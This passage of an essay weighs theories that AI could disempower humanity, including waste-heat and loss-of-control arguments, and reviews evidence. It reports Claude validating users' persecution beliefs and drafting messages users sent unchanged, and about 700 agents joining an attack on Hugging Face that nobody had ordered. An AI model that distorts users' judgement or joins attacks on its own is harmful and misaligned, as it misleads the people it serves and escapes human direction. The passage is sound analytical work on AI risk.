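The premise about physical conditions needs more support than it gets. Factories make computer chips with heat and chemicals that would kill a person, but thousands of people live safely near such factories because the dangerous conditions stay inside. The theory needs to explain why those conditions would eventually cover the Earth.

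Waste heat is one way AI could make the world unlivable. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and almost all of it ends up as heat. If a machine economy increased that rate by 3% a year, using nuclear power or sunlight collected in space, it would use about 370 times as much energy after 200 years. The heat would come to roughly 14 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly four times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That would probably make most places where people now live too hot to survive in. At 30% growth a year, energy use would reach the same level in 23 years.

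The strong version requires a mechanism like this, since it would reach everybody, including people who had nothing to do with machines. But the theory has to assume a lot. Energy use would have to keep growing at that rate on Earth, even though machines don't need air and could find more sunlight elsewhere, and both humans and machines would have to fail to restrain it in time.

### The dispute over control

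Most of the disagreement concerns the premise that no system can control itself well enough. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* supports it with a comparison from physics. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is predictable. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny measurement error grows until forecasts of their paths are useless. If the world resembles the three bodies more than the gas, even a superintelligent system could not predict the effects of its actions for long.

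Critics reply that prediction isn't the only way to control errors. Selection needs variation, and engineers can make copying extremely accurate. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its instructions and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point. If the machine always follows the majority, the chance that two copies fail together in this way is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

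or three in a trillion. With five copies it is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. If every change arose from a copying error, selection would have almost nothing to work on.

Defenders accept that this is true of copying code. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one of them answers that backups work well in aircraft because the software does not constantly change. A machine that learns constantly changes its own instructions, and if it learns something harmful, a perfect copy of it will be harmful too. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on accurate copying alone.

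Control doesn't have to be perfect, however. The formula for lost resilience also works for harmful parts. If ten appear each month, they multiply by 5% a month and the system removes 10% of them a month, their number levels off at

10/(0.10 − 0.05) = 200.

The number of parts grows without limit only if they multiply at least as fast as they are removed. Selection would favour parts that were harder to detect, so detection would have to keep improving. But the theory's defenders need to show that detection must eventually fail.

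Their claim that larger systems are harder to control is also doubtful. Elephants don't get far more cancer than people, even though they have dozens of times as many cells that could become cancerous. This seems to be partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells self-destruct. The comparison has limits, because an elephant's defences only have to last one lifetime and they protect the elephant, while defences in a machine ecosystem might protect the machines without protecting people.

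Another defender points to Boeing. In 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, even though two earlier crashes had led to much closer scrutiny of the company. He argues that control fails where nobody thought to look, and that a system acting on the whole world would have many such places. But the passengers survived, regulators grounded similar aircraft, and inspectors checked the bolts. Critics accept that errors get through, but the incident doesn't show that they accumulate until control is lost.

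An impossibility claim has to rule out every design anyone could build, so plausible examples are not enough. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that the theory is plausible and leaves the proof of the premise about control to others. When a commenter asked where to find this proof, a defender replied, perhaps sincerely, that readers must first spend time understanding the shape of the argument, which left the commenter with no proof to check.

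Substrate-needs convergence also gives no timescale. One critic suspects that it is true only over infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Defenders deny this, but they don't say whether to expect the outcome in fifty years or fifty million, so no observation in the near future could count against the theory. It is the only one of these theories whose conclusion is as strong as the strong version, but it has the least support.

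### Evidence so far

No study has tested any of these theories as a whole, because the self-sufficient machines and institutions without people that they involve do not exist. Some recent evidence is relevant to the early steps the theories describe.

The largest study of how AI affects people's judgement is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to classify 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt values that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Two of Sharma's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

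A serious risk of false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted values in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases of each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire messages to partners or relatives, which users seem to have sent unchanged.

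Rare cases can still affect many people. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 77,000 would carry a serious risk of false beliefs. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations higher, so ratings seem to be a poor measure here of what helps people, and a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse. The risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

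The study measured the potential for harm, and mostly could not track what users did afterwards. It also did not compare the AI's advice with what the same people would have received from friends or websites. It is reasonable evidence that AI sometimes weakens a person's judgement. It provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over governments or companies, and none about whether they could still feed themselves.

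Interacting AI agents can also do harm that nobody planned. METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face although nobody had ordered it. The incident does not show that people cannot stop such agents.

To detect whether people are losing influence over institutions, researchers would have to measure that influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the share of popular culture that people create. They would also track how complicated laws become, since people cannot easily challenge laws they don't understand.

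Some of these signs could appear late. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified forecast, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years while AI takes over more and more tasks. Machines make the remaining human work more valuable because each finished product still needs some of it. Wages then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks, as too many workers compete for the remaining jobs. On this forecast, people could not tell from years of rising wages whether they were about to lose their economic influence.
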